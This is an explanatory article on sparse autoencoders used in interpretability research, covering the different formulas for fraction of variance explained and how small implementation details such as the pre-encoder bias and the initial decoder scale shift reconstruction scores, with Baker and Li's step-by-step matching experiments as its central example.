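# How small changes to a sparse autoencoder's architecture affect the variance it explains

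## Sparse autoencoders and the fraction of variance explained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models, for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how. They usually evaluate an SAE by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the share of the variation in the larger network's activity that the SAE reproduces. They hope the learned directions are the ones the larger network uses, but a high FVE is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because minor details of an SAE's design can noticeably change the score, and other details can change the learned directions without affecting it.

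### From activations to a dictionary

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In the small model that Baker and Li (2025) studied in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, this list has 512 entries. On the standard account, many entries respond to several unrelated concepts rather than to a single one, such as "this text is in French".

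The usual explanation is superposition. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes this as the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by packing them into roughly perpendicular directions. A feature here is a direction that the network uses to represent something. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference stays tolerable as long as only a few features are active on any one token. The linear representation hypothesis, which *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* takes as its background, applies the same idea to language models in general and holds that their activations are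 sparse sums of feature directions.

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. In the version that Baker and Li trained, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list $f$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The SAE first subtracts a learned vector $b_{\text{dec}}$, called the pre-encoder bias in this role. It then takes the dot product of the result with each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds a separate bias for each row, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU). Each number in the resulting vector $f$ is the activation of one hidden unit, or latent. There are more latents than input dimensions. Baker and Li's SAE has 2,048 latents for 512 dimensions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger SAE, with 16 million latents, on activations from GPT-4 for *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*.

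A selection rule then determines which latents stay active. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, for example, latents with values 5, 0.2, 3 and 0 become 5, 0, 3 and 0. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so one token may use more than $k$ latents and another fewer. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and keeps the values that exceed it. The average number of latents active on a token is the SAE's $L_0$.

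The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the survivors:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f_{\text{top}k} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one latent. In the example with four latents, the reconstruction is five times the first latent's direction, plus three times the third's, plus the bias. The decoder directions together form the SAE's dictionary, and its width is the number of directions.

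Some SAEs subtract the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the input $x$ before encoding, but the basic form in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, feeds $x$ to the encoder unchanged. With the subtraction, the encoder computes $W_{\text{enc}}x + (b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}b_{\text{dec}})$ before applying its activation function. Since $b_{\text{enc}}$ can take any value, an SAE without the subtraction can compute exactly the same functions. If the subtraction changes the fraction of variance explained, it must do so by changing where training starts and the path it takes.

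Training adjusts all these weights to shrink the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$. Under TopK that is nearly the whole loss, because the selection rule already enforces sparsity. Older SAEs keep every positive latent and add a penalty instead:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1$$

The second term is the sum of the latents' values times a constant $\lambda$. This penalty is meant to push small values to zero, but it also lowers values that should be large, a bias known as shrinkage. The penalty works only if the decoder directions have a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could halve every latent, double every direction, and reduce the penalty without becoming sparser.

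Many designs add another loss term to deal with latents that stop activating during training. These dead latents get no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can't revive them. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without any countermeasure. Their remedy, which Baker and Li also used, combines an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones with initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. With both in place, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

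### Why good reconstruction was supposed to find the features

Researchers want a sparse autoencoder to learn a faithful feature basis, meaning a dictionary whose directions match the features the network uses. There is a decent argument for using reconstruction as a means to that end.

Suppose the linear representation hypothesis is right, and the activation on each token is a sum of perhaps 30 feature directions drawn from tens of thousands. A dictionary of the true directions can reconstruct that activation with 30 latents and almost no error, while a dictionary of arbitrary directions needs far more latents because it has to combine several to approximate each true direction. So training an SAE to reconstruct well with few latents should push its directions towards the true ones.

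In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) writes that a language model's true features are unknown, so researchers can't check directly whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found them and rely on proxies instead. According to the paper, architectural progress comes from using those proxies to compare small changes, such as a different penalty, a new activation function or a better auxiliary loss. Later work builds on whichever variant scored best. Karvonen and colleagues note that most work on improving SAEs mainly measures whether reconstruction gets better at a given sparsity.

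One flaw in this argument is that perfect reconstruction at perfect sparsity does not imply a faithful dictionary. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that a hypothetical, infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per token could reconstruct perfectly by giving every possible activation its own direction, yet it would reveal no structure.

Feature absorption is a more practical problem. Karvonen and colleagues use the example of a pig, which is always a mammal. On a token about a pig, a faithful dictionary uses two latents, one for "pig" and one for "mammal". A less faithful dictionary uses a single latent whose direction is the sum of the two, and its "mammal" latent covers only other mammals. If the two features have steady strengths, the reconstruction is equally good with one fewer active latent. Under TopK, another latent can use the free slot, which raises FVE, so the training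 objective favours the less faithful dictionary.

Evidence from real SAEs supports the same conclusion, though less firmly than it first appears. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds, including the Matryoshka SAE, which contains nested smaller dictionaries that must each reconstruct the input on their own. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK at a given sparsity, but scored best on five of the suite's eight measures for $L_0$ between 40 and 200. Two of those five, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, test whether deleting a few latents removes one concept and spares others. Chanin later found that scores on both can fall as an SAE trains, and recommends against using either. The Matryoshka SAE's lead on the other three, absorption, sparse probing and the disentanglement test RAVEL, does not depend on those two measures.

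Chanin's audit also helps to explain why researchers keep going back to reconstruction, which can be measured very consistently. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in one setting, with three seeds each, and scored them on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics separated the variants with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. But passing such a test doesn't show that a metric is useful, since, as Chanin points out, an arbitrary function of the latents would also pass if it gave the same answer every time.

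### Five ways to compute one score

Write $x_n$ for the activation on token $n$, $\hat{x}_n$ for its reconstruction and $\mu$ for the mean activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \mu\rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$$

The numerator is the SAE's total squared error, and the denominator is the total squared error from always predicting the mean. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), which uses this definition, notes that when the squared error is larger than the variance, FVU exceeds 1 and FVE is negative. Gao and colleagues report the same ratio as normalized mean squared error. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark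 built on artificial data, also uses it and calls one minus the ratio explained variance, or $R^2$.

Since both sums run over all tokens before the division, this version is a ratio of sums. Other versions go by the same names, and StefanHex, in *PSA*, a forum post written as a warning to other researchers, set out how they differ. One of them divides first and averages afterwards:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{tokens}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n\rVert^2}{\lVert x_n - \mu\rVert^2}$$

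The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated as a ratio of sums or as an average of per-token ratios. For example, suppose a large sample includes two tokens. One lies at a squared distance of 100 from the sample mean, and the SAE reconstructs it with a squared error of 1. The other lies at a squared distance of 1 and has a squared error of 0.5. For these two tokens, the ratio of sums is 1.5 divided by 101, an FVU of about 1.5%. The separate ratios are 1% and 50%, which average 25.5%. The SAE therefore explains either 98.5% or 74.5% of the variance, depending on the calculation.

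A change can even improve one version while worsening the other. If a new design raises the error on the far token from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the error on the near one from 0.5 to 0.25, the ratio of sums worsens from 1.5% to 1.7%, but the average of ratios improves from 25.5% to about 13%.

According to StefanHex, SAEBench and the SAE training library SAELens both computed the average of ratios. The code stored one ratio per token and took the mean at the end. StefanHex thought the ratio of sums was more sensible and could find no natural quantity that the average of ratios corresponds to. A reader of the post suspected a bug, because a token near the mean has a denominator near zero. StefanHex was in touch with SAEBench's developers about changing the code or offering both versions. Comparing an explained variance from either tool with a number from elsewhere therefore requires knowing which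 version of the software produced it.

StefanHex had found the problem when comparing SAEs with simple clustering, which replaces each activation by the centre of its cluster. Clustering appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, a level that only SAEs with an $L_0$ above 100 reached. But the clustering scores were ratios of sums and the SAE scores were averages of ratios, and the result did not hold once this mismatch was corrected. Across a range of SAEs, the two definitions gave roughly proportional scores, so using either one consistently mostly gave the same ranking, although the factor between them varied between layers.

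The ratio of sums has its own weakness, because a handful of tokens can determine it. A few tokens, including the first in a text, have activations 10 to 100 times as long as any other token's. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that fewer than one token in a thousand would dominate its sums, and that in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B such tokens account for essentially all of the reconstruction error. The paper leaves them out of its scores. Gao and colleagues instead avoid the problem by scaling every activation to the same length before passing it to the SAE. A single direction with very large variance can distort the ratio in a similar way, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a content FVU, computed without the direction of greatest variance.

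*Deep Latents, Long Memory* also departs from the standard formula by not subtracting the mean in the denominator, a difference the paper notes. Its "explained variance" is therefore the recovered share of the activations' squared length. When the mean activation is far from zero, this denominator is larger than the variance, so the same error gives a higher score.

Another version computes a separate FVU for each dimension of the activation vector and averages the results:

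$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{dims}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\sum_n (x_{nj} - \hat{x}_{nj})^2}{\sum_n (x_{nj} - \mu_j)^2}$$

As in the two-token example, this average can differ greatly from the ratio of sums. If two dimensions have variances of 100 and 1, and squared errors of 1 and 0.5, the average is 25.5% and the ratio of sums is 1.5%. The average gives every dimension equal weight, however little it varies. It also depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the space changes the average but not the ratio of sums. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) averages over dimensions in this way when it measures how much of an SAE's error a linear map can predict.

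The last version replaces the squared error by the variance of the error. Baker and Li use it, in the form

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)}$$

and so does *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) takes the matching FVU as its main metric. The mean squared error of any prediction equals the variance of its error plus the square of its average error. This version drops the second part. A reconstruction that is off by the same fixed vector on every token, however long the vector, scores a perfect 1.

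The scikit-learn documentation for *sklearn.metrics.explained_variance_score* gives an example with targets 3, −0.5, 2 and 7 and predictions 2.5, 0, 2 and 8, for which the explained variance is 0.957. The predictions are too high by 0.25 on average, but explained variance ignores this offset. The ordinary $R^2$ counts it as error and is therefore lower, at 0.949. The documentation advises using $R^2$ in most cases.

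For a trained SAE, the gap is probably small, because the decoder bias can absorb any constant offset and training on squared error pushes it to do so. An offset can reappear when someone tests the SAE on text unlike its training data, and the choice of formula then matters more.

The explained variance functions from scikit-learn and Lightning AI both use the variance of the error and, by default, give every dimension equal weight. Their default settings therefore combine two of these departures from the ratio of sums, but the result is still called explained variance.

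FVE can still be useful for studying small changes to an SAE, but the size of a difference in FVE depends on the formula used to compute it. Two designs are comparable when the same code scores them on the same tokens. An FVE of 0.85 in one paper may not be comparable to an FVE of 0.80 in another.

A related score, loss recovered, measures how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. It equals $(L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}})/(L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}})$, where $L_{\text{zero}}$, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ and $L_{\text{orig}}$ are the model's next-token prediction losses with the activation set to zero, with the reconstruction, and with the original activation. Setting the activation to zero raises the loss so much that even poor reconstructions score well. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet with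 it in place GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

### Small changes and large swings

A small architectural change here means one that alters only how an SAE computes its output or how it is initialized, often in a single line of code. Examples include adding or removing a bias, changing the decoder's initial scale, normalizing the input, changing the rule for selecting latents, and constraining the weights.

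Changing the sparsity level does not count as a change of architecture here, because it moves FVE almost by definition. When more latents are active, the decoder can use more of them to reconstruct the input. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs as a function of width and $k$. For 32,768 latents it gives an FVU of about 0.47 at $k = 32$ and 0.43 at $k = 64$, so doubling $k$ lowers FVU by about 0.04. A change of architecture that raised $L_0$ unnoticed could produce much of that gain without being any better. TopK prevents this by fixing $L_0$ in advance, but JumpReLU does not. In one of Baker and Li's experiments, noise in the latents reduced the number of active latents in a JumpReLU SAE from its target of 256 to 122. Karvonen and colleagues advise training every new design at several sparsity levels alongside comparable baselines.

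Changing the data is also a separate matter, because it alters the variance in the denominator as well as the error. The random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data, is not a design choice, but it does change the score slightly. The seed spread is the standard deviation of a score across runs that differ only in their seed, and all other changes are judged against it.

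Two SAE designs in Baker and Li's study differ in a few implementation details and have average FVEs of 0.846 and 0.828. Most readers would consider this difference of 0.018 unimportant on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The difference is larger relative to the variance the SAE fails to explain. FVU rises from 0.154 to 0.172, so the worse design leaves about 12% more variance unexplained. This relative figure depends heavily on the starting point. A fall of 0.018 from an FVE of 0.50 adds less than 4% to the unexplained variance, while the same fall from 0.99 nearly triples it. When FVE is close to 1, a small difference in FVE can therefore mean a large relative change in unexplained variance.

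The same difference is very large compared with the spread across seeds, which is about 0.001 in Baker and Li's runs. They express the gap as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the mean of the two standard deviations, and get 16.5. At a $d$ of about 4, they add, the scores of two groups of 13 runs typically no longer overlap at all. A $d$ of 16.5 therefore shows that the difference is real, but not that it matters, as Baker and Li also warn, because even a trivial difference has a large $d$ when the spread is tiny.

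Many published comparisons train each design only once, so they don't measure how much the score varies between seeds. Chanin gives a rule for comparing two single scores. If the standard deviation is estimated from five runs, the scores must differ by more than about 3.9 standard deviations for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. Chanin applies the rule to repeated evaluations of one trained SAE, which leaves out the variation between training runs, but the same arithmetic works for training seeds. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.001, a gap of less than about 0.004 between two single runs could easily be due to chance. The 0.001 figure comes from one layer of one small language model, however, and scores may vary more for larger SAEs on larger models.

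## Six one-line implementation details

The two SAE designs whose average scores differ by 0.018 are a variational SAE, which normally adds random noise to its latents, and a TopK SAE with an extra penalty. With the noise switched off, they have the same training objective, and the difference in FVE comes entirely from choices in the code, most of them a single line long. Baker and Li traced the difference to individual choices by training many copies of each SAE and changing one choice at a time.

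### The variational SAE without its noise

An ordinary SAE computes one number for each latent. A variational SAE computes a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, then draws the latent's value at random from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance. Its loss includes a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which pulls every Gaussian towards the standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. Baker and Li hypothesized that the noise would limit how much information each latent could carry, and so push the dictionary towards more general directions. For a single latent, the KL term is

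$$\mathrm{KL}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i^2\big)$$

The configuration that they released fixes every variance at 1 and samples nothing. Then $\sigma_i^2 - 1$ is zero, $\log \sigma_i^2$ is zero, and summing over the latents leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu \rVert^2$$

The same result follows from the definition. The KL divergence is the average, over values $z$ drawn from the first Gaussian, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. When both variances are 1, that logarithm is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2$, which simplifies to $\mu z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2$. The average of $z$ is $\mu$, so the expression averages to $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2$.

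With sampling off, each latent simply takes its mean as its value. The full loss is therefore

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert \mu \rVert^2$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL term. This is the loss of a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty, a penalty on the squares of the latents. Nothing probabilistic is left in it. (Switching the noise back on does far more damage to FVE than any detail discussed here, because it scrambles the selection of latents.)

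An L2 penalty doesn't favour general directions either, as Baker and Li argue. Suppose the decoder directions all have length 1 and the SAE has to represent a component of size $c$. The penalty is $c^2$ if one latent carries the component alone, but only $2(c/2)^2 = c^2/2$ if two latents with the same direction carry half each. If anything, the penalty encourages the SAE to spread one direction over several latents.

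Sharing a direction also improves the reconstruction. With the loss as written and $\beta = 1$, the best value for a single latent is $\tfrac{2}{3}c$, which leaves a third of the component missing, or 11% of its square. Two latents with the same direction each take the value $0.4c$, for a total of $0.8c$, which leaves only 4% of the square missing. The duplicate uses one of the $k$ active places, so the SAE can't do this for every component, but an objective that rewards duplicates is a poor fit if the aim is a dictionary with one direction per feature.

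### Measuring a gap between two groups of runs

Baker and Li ran the comparison on GELU-1L, a language model with a single transformer layer, using SAEs with 2,048 latents and $k = 256$. They call a group of runs with the same configuration an arm. Most arms have 13 runs, each with its own seed.

They used a permutation test to check whether two arms really differ. The test pools the scores of both arms, splits them into two groups in other ways, and counts how often the new groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. The number of runs limits how significant a result can be. Twelve scores can be split into two groups of six in 924 ways. If every run in one arm beats every run in the other, only the true split and the same split with the arms swapped produce a gap that large, so the p-value is 2/924, or about 0.002. That corresponds to 3.07 standard deviations of a normal distribution,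 the maximum for six runs per arm however large the effect is. With 13 runs per arm there are more than ten million splits, and the maximum rises above five standard deviations.

Significance is therefore a poor guide to size here, since most of the effects reach the maximum possible significance. Cohen's $d$ has no such limit, because it measures a gap as a multiple of the seed spread. The gap of 0.018 has a $d$ of 16.5, which implies an average seed spread of about 0.0011. Multiplying the other values of $d$ by 0.0011 gives rough estimates of the corresponding FVE changes. The table also divides each change by 0.154, the FVU of the penalized TopK SAE.

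| Detail | Runs compared | Size of $d$ on FVE | Change in FVE (estimate) | Share of unexplained variance (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-encoder bias, present or absent | 6 and 13 | 39.7 | 0.043 | 28% |
| ReLU on the mean, present or absent | 13 and 13 | 32.5 | 0.035 | 23% |
| Initial decoder scale, 0.1 or 1 | 13 and 13 | 23.1 | 0.025 | 16% |
| Decoder-gradient projection, on or off | 13 and 13 | 14.3 | 0.016 | 10% |
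| KL warmup, 1,000 steps or none | 6 and 6 | 6.9 | 0.008 | 5% |
| Distribution of the initial weights | 13 and 13 | 4.7 | 0.005 | 3% |

The last two columns assume that the spread across seeds is the same in every arm, which may not be true. The figures for the pre-encoder bias and the warmup are the least certain because they rely on arms with six runs each from an earlier pilot, and a standard deviation estimated from six runs can easily be off by a third.

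Even so, the changes are large by the standards for deliberate improvements. In the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that it was generally excited by a change that consistently lowered the training loss by at least 1%. All six details have estimated effects of 3% or more on the reconstruction error, though the percentages are not strictly comparable because the training loss also includes a sparsity penalty.

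### How each detail could act

**The pre-encoder bias** has the largest effect, although it can only change the course of training. It most likely helps by subtracting the mean activation. Without this subtraction, every input contains the mean, so latents whose encoder rows point along it get higher pre-activations on every token and take places in the top $k$. Each of the 2,048 latents must then learn its own offset to correct for this, whereas a single shared bias vector can correct all of them. In *Training SAEs*, a set of practical notes, Stevens tells readers not to bother subtracting the mean from their data, since the SAE can learn to do it.

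Anthropic researchers introduced the pre-encoder bias to SAEs of this kind in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), after finding that their autoencoder failed without it on toy problems with an offset. They later reported a side effect in the February 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*. Some neurons in the language model were only weakly active across the whole dataset, so subtracting the bias gave them a nearly constant, nonzero value. A latent could use these neurons as a second, hidden bias by giving them weights of the opposite sign. Whenever the gradient pushed a latent down, it lowered both the real bias and the hidden one. By April 2024, the team had dropped the pre-encoder bias from its published recipe.

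That mechanism would affect both the reconstruction and how often latents are active. In Baker and Li's runs, the bias changes the number of rarely used latents far more than it changes FVE, with $d$ values of 122 and 175 on two measures of rare use.

**The ReLU on the mean** sets negative means to zero before TopK selects the largest. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU in their TopK code, but found that it made no visible difference to the training curves, because the $k$ largest values are almost always positive for reasonable choices of $k$. In Baker and Li's runs it is the second most influential detail. This may be because they select 256 of 2,048 latents, and a token may have fewer than 256 positive values. Without the ReLU, TopK would fill the remaining places with negative values, which subtract their latents' directions from the reconstruction. The penalty could also contribute.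 If it covers all the means and not only the selected ones, then without a ReLU it also penalizes negative values. Pushing an unwanted latent well below the cut-off would then increase the penalty, whereas a ReLU would set the value to zero and avoid this.

**The initial decoder scale** is the length of the decoder directions at the start of training. Anthropic's 2024 recipe allows anything from 0.05 to 1, a range the team says it set "in an unprincipled way", and suggests 0.1 for most cases. When the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, the scale enters the calculation twice, so reducing it from 1 to 0.1 makes the first reconstruction a hundred times smaller. For random directions and the sizes in this study, the first reconstruction has about 1.4 times the right length in the direction of the input at a scale of 1, and just over 1% of it at a scale of 0.1. If the code resets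 the decoder directions to length 1 after the first step, only the encoder keeps the small scale, and the reconstruction starts at about 14%. Training therefore begins by shrinking the latents at a scale of 1 and growing them at 0.1, before it is settled which latents reach the top $k$.

Gao and colleagues tested a similar change, scaling the encoder so that the first reconstructions had the same length as the inputs. They found no effect as long as the encoder started as the decoder's transpose. But their SAE had 131,072 latents, a $k$ of 32 and no penalty on the size of the latents, so the scale may matter mainly with such a penalty.

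**The decoder-gradient projection** comes from the same 2023 article as the pre-encoder bias. Many SAEs keep each decoder direction at length 1 by rescaling it after every training step. The gradient doesn't account for this rescaling, so part of it usually points along the direction itself and would only change its length. Rescaling cancels that part of the step, but Adam, the usual optimizer, has already added it to the running averages that determine later steps. The projection removes that part of the gradient before Adam uses it. In Transformer Circuits Thread, the Anthropic team reported "a small but real reduction in total loss" from doing so. Stevens implements it in a few lines of code and says the purpose is to stop Adam from doing "anything funny" with its averages.

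**KL warmup** gradually raises the weight of the KL term over the first 1,000 steps. Early in training, most latents don't yet have a useful direction, so a full penalty would suppress them too soon. Anthropic's February 2024 update describes the equivalent problem with an L1 penalty as "a constant struggle". The team's April recipe raises the penalty over the first 5% of training, while the recipe in Anthropic's January 2025 *Circuits Updates* raises it over the entire run. The gradient of an L2 penalty shrinks as a latent's value approaches zero, so L2 should suppress weak latents less than L1 does. This may be why the warmup matters relatively little here.

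**The distribution of the initial weights** has the smallest effect of the six and is the detail a reader of a paper is least likely to notice. Published recipes differ here too. The 2023 article used PyTorch's default uniform distribution, Gao and colleagues chose directions uniformly at random and set their length to 1, and Anthropic's 2025 recipe draws each decoder weight from a uniform range that depends on the size of the input. Drawing new weights from the same distribution with a different seed changes FVE by about 0.001, while changing the distribution changes it by nearly five times as much. One possible reason is that encoder rows that start slightly longer produce larger values and so are in the top $k$ more often, and the distribution determines how much the lengths vary.

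### Matching the details one by one

After measuring the details separately, Baker and Li tested whether the details together account for the whole gap between the two implementations. They took the variational SAE without noise and changed its code step by step to match the penalized TopK SAE, a sequence they call a ladder. At the lowest rung, R0, the two SAEs already share the warmup and the form of the bias, and each further rung matches one more detail. The ladder covers five of the six details because it leaves out the ReLU on the mean.

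| Rung | Newly matched detail | Variational SAE's FVE minus the TopK SAE's | Size of $d$ | Change in unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | KL warmup and bias form | +0.006 (estimate) | 5.7 | −4% |
| R1 | Initial decoder scale | −0.018 | 16.5 | +12% |
| R2 | Gradient projection | −0.004 (estimate) | 3.8 | +3% |
| R3 | Distribution of the initial weights | +0.0003 | 0.3 | −0.2% |

At R0 the variational SAE reconstructs slightly better than its twin. Giving both the same initial decoder scale removes one difference between them, but it makes the variational SAE clearly worse and produces the gap of 0.018. The gap falls to 0.0003, well within the seed spread, only when all five details match.

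The widening at R1 makes sense if the remaining differences partly cancelled each other out at R0. The mismatch in decoder scale was raising the variational SAE's explained variance by about 0.024, while the mismatches in projection and initial weights were lowering it by about 0.014 and 0.004. Removing the decoder mismatch left the two that lowered it. These amounts agree with the first table's estimates for the separate details, but the two tables may share some runs, so the agreement is mostly a check on the arithmetic.

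A researcher who stopped at R0 could have reported that the variational SAE was a modest improvement, while one who matched one more detail, which looks more careful, could have reported that it was a failure. Both results would have been highly significant and reproducible across seeds, but both conclusions about the variational objective would have been wrong, because it is identical to the objective it was compared with.

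SAEs that match on one metric can also differ on another. At R1, where the FVE gap is widest, the two SAEs have statistically indistinguishable numbers of rarely used latents, so comparing only those numbers would have missed the gap.

### A detail that matters only with a penalty

The effects in the first table can depend on the SAE in which they are measured. Baker and Li also switched the gradient projection on and off in a TopK SAE with no penalty, again with 13 runs per arm. The projection's $d$ on FVE was 0.3, compared with 14.3 in the SAE with the penalty, and they detected no effect on any of the four metrics they tracked. They call this comparison exploratory because they did not plan it in advance.

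A short calculation suggests why the penalty makes the difference. Take one latent with value $f$ and decoder direction $w$, and suppose that training has finished. Multiplying the latent's encoder row and bias by a number slightly above 1 makes $f$ larger in the same proportion, which changes both the reconstruction and the penalty. Since training has finished, this change can't lower the loss any further, and the two effects must balance. Ignoring any changes in which latents TopK selects, this gives

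$$2\sum_n f_n\,(x_n - \hat{x}_n)\cdot w = \beta \sum_n f_n^2$$

Lengthening the decoder direction $w$ would change the reconstruction in exactly the same way, but without increasing the penalty. So the gradient on $w$ still has a component parallel to $w$ that pushes it to grow, with a strength given by the right-hand side of the equation. With a penalty, this component never goes away. Each step lengthens $w$ and the rescaling undoes it, so Adam's averages accumulate a component that achieves nothing. When $\beta$ is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and by the end of training the projection has no parallel component left to remove.

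An L1 penalty produces a similar pull, which fits the small benefit the Anthropic team found in 2023 with an L1-trained SAE. Gao and colleagues kept the projection in their TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty. If the result for GELU-1L holds more widely, the projection probably does little in those SAEs. Other parts of standard recipes may well be left over from designs that needed them.

### Credit and blame for a gap in FVE

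A researcher with a new idea for an SAE usually implements it in new code and compares it with an existing baseline. The result then reflects both the idea and every other difference between the two programs. Existing recipes differ on several of the six details. Gao and colleagues use a pre-encoder bias, start the decoder directions at length 1 and project the gradient. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe has no pre-encoder bias, suggests an initial length of 0.1 and leaves the length of the directions free, so it doesn't need the projection. A new design based on one recipe and tested against a baseline based on the other would differ from that baseline in all three of these details as well as in the new idea.

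The 2023 article in Transformer Circuits Thread says that its modifications were introduced at different stages of the research and can interact, and it offers intuition and anecdotal evidence instead of rigorous ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time. The April 2024 and January 2025 recipes come with similar caveats about testing. Accidental changes can also help. In February 2024, the same team at Anthropic reported that its code for reviving dead latents had a bug that treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and that fixing the bug made the training loss worse.

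Baker and Li initially blamed the wrong cause for a gap in their own results. In the 2025 version of their paper, they reported that the variational SAE performed worse than a standard TopK SAE and had many more dead latents. They thought the KL term pushed latents towards zero so hard that many died, leaving the SAE with too little capacity. This explanation was plausible because the KL term does pull latents towards zero and was the most conspicuous difference between the two designs.

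The 2026 version undermines this account. In one pair of existing SAEs, trained on the language model Pythia-70M, the TopK baseline had an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents and the variational SAE did not. Only 1,474 of the variational SAE's 8,192 latents were live, so 82% were dead. Gao and colleagues found that a similar share can die in ordinary TopK SAEs without countermeasures, so the missing auxiliary loss alone could explain most of the deaths. In the variant that does sample its latents, removing the KL term recovers only 3.9% of the lost reconstruction.

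The KL term probably still hurts reconstruction. In the 2026 experiments, a TopK SAE reaches an FVE of 0.900 with no penalty and 0.846 with the L2 penalty. If the penalty is the only relevant difference between them, it lowers FVE by about 0.054 and increases unexplained variance by roughly half, which is more than the estimated effect of any of the six details. Some loss is expected because the penalty shrinks every latent. The 2025 version's claim that the KL term hurts reconstruction in this setting may therefore be correct, but a variational SAE without noise does no worse than a TopK SAE with the same penalty.

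The remedy in the 2026 version is to switch off the new design's key idea, build the plainest SAE that should be equivalent to what remains, and check that the two score the same. If they don't, something other than the idea is affecting the score. The check takes many runs (the ladder needed 13 for each rung), but it is practical on a small model. It can also reveal problems that more seeds can't, since more seeds would only have made the gap at R1 look more certain.

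### Better reconstruction with more near-dead latents

The 2025 explanation also assumed that an SAE with more idle latents reconstructs worse. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that large numbers of dead latents made the error substantially worse. Across nine arms without noise, however, Baker and Li found that the arms that reconstructed better had more near-dead latents. They counted the latents selected less than a tenth as often as they would be if TopK used all latents equally, and those selected less than half as often. The rank correlation with FVE was 0.90 for the first count and 0.78 for the second.

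"Near-dead" is a relative term, which makes the pattern less paradoxical. With 256 of 2,048 latents active on every token, each latent would be active on 12.5% of tokens if all were used equally. The two thresholds are therefore 1.25% and 6.25% of tokens. In the SAEs of the 2023 Transformer Circuits Thread article, latents were typically active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, and many of them were easy to interpret. All of those would count as near-dead in the GELU-1L study. An arm with more near-dead latents may therefore just use its latents less evenly, with some for common patterns and others for rarer ones, and this could well be a better way to reconstruct language model activations.

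The correlation is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. It was an exploratory finding from nine arms that share much of their code, and the pre-encoder bias affects both FVE and near-dead latents so strongly that it might produce much of the correlation by itself. R2 on the ladder is also an exception, because the variational SAE there reconstructs slightly worse than the TopK SAE and has more near-dead latents. The initial decoder scale moves the two near-dead counts in opposite directions, so the sign of its effect depends on the threshold. Still, the result is a good reason to avoid treating the number of idle latents as a measure of an SAE's quality, or attributing a low FVE to them without a controlled test.

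### How far the result might generalize

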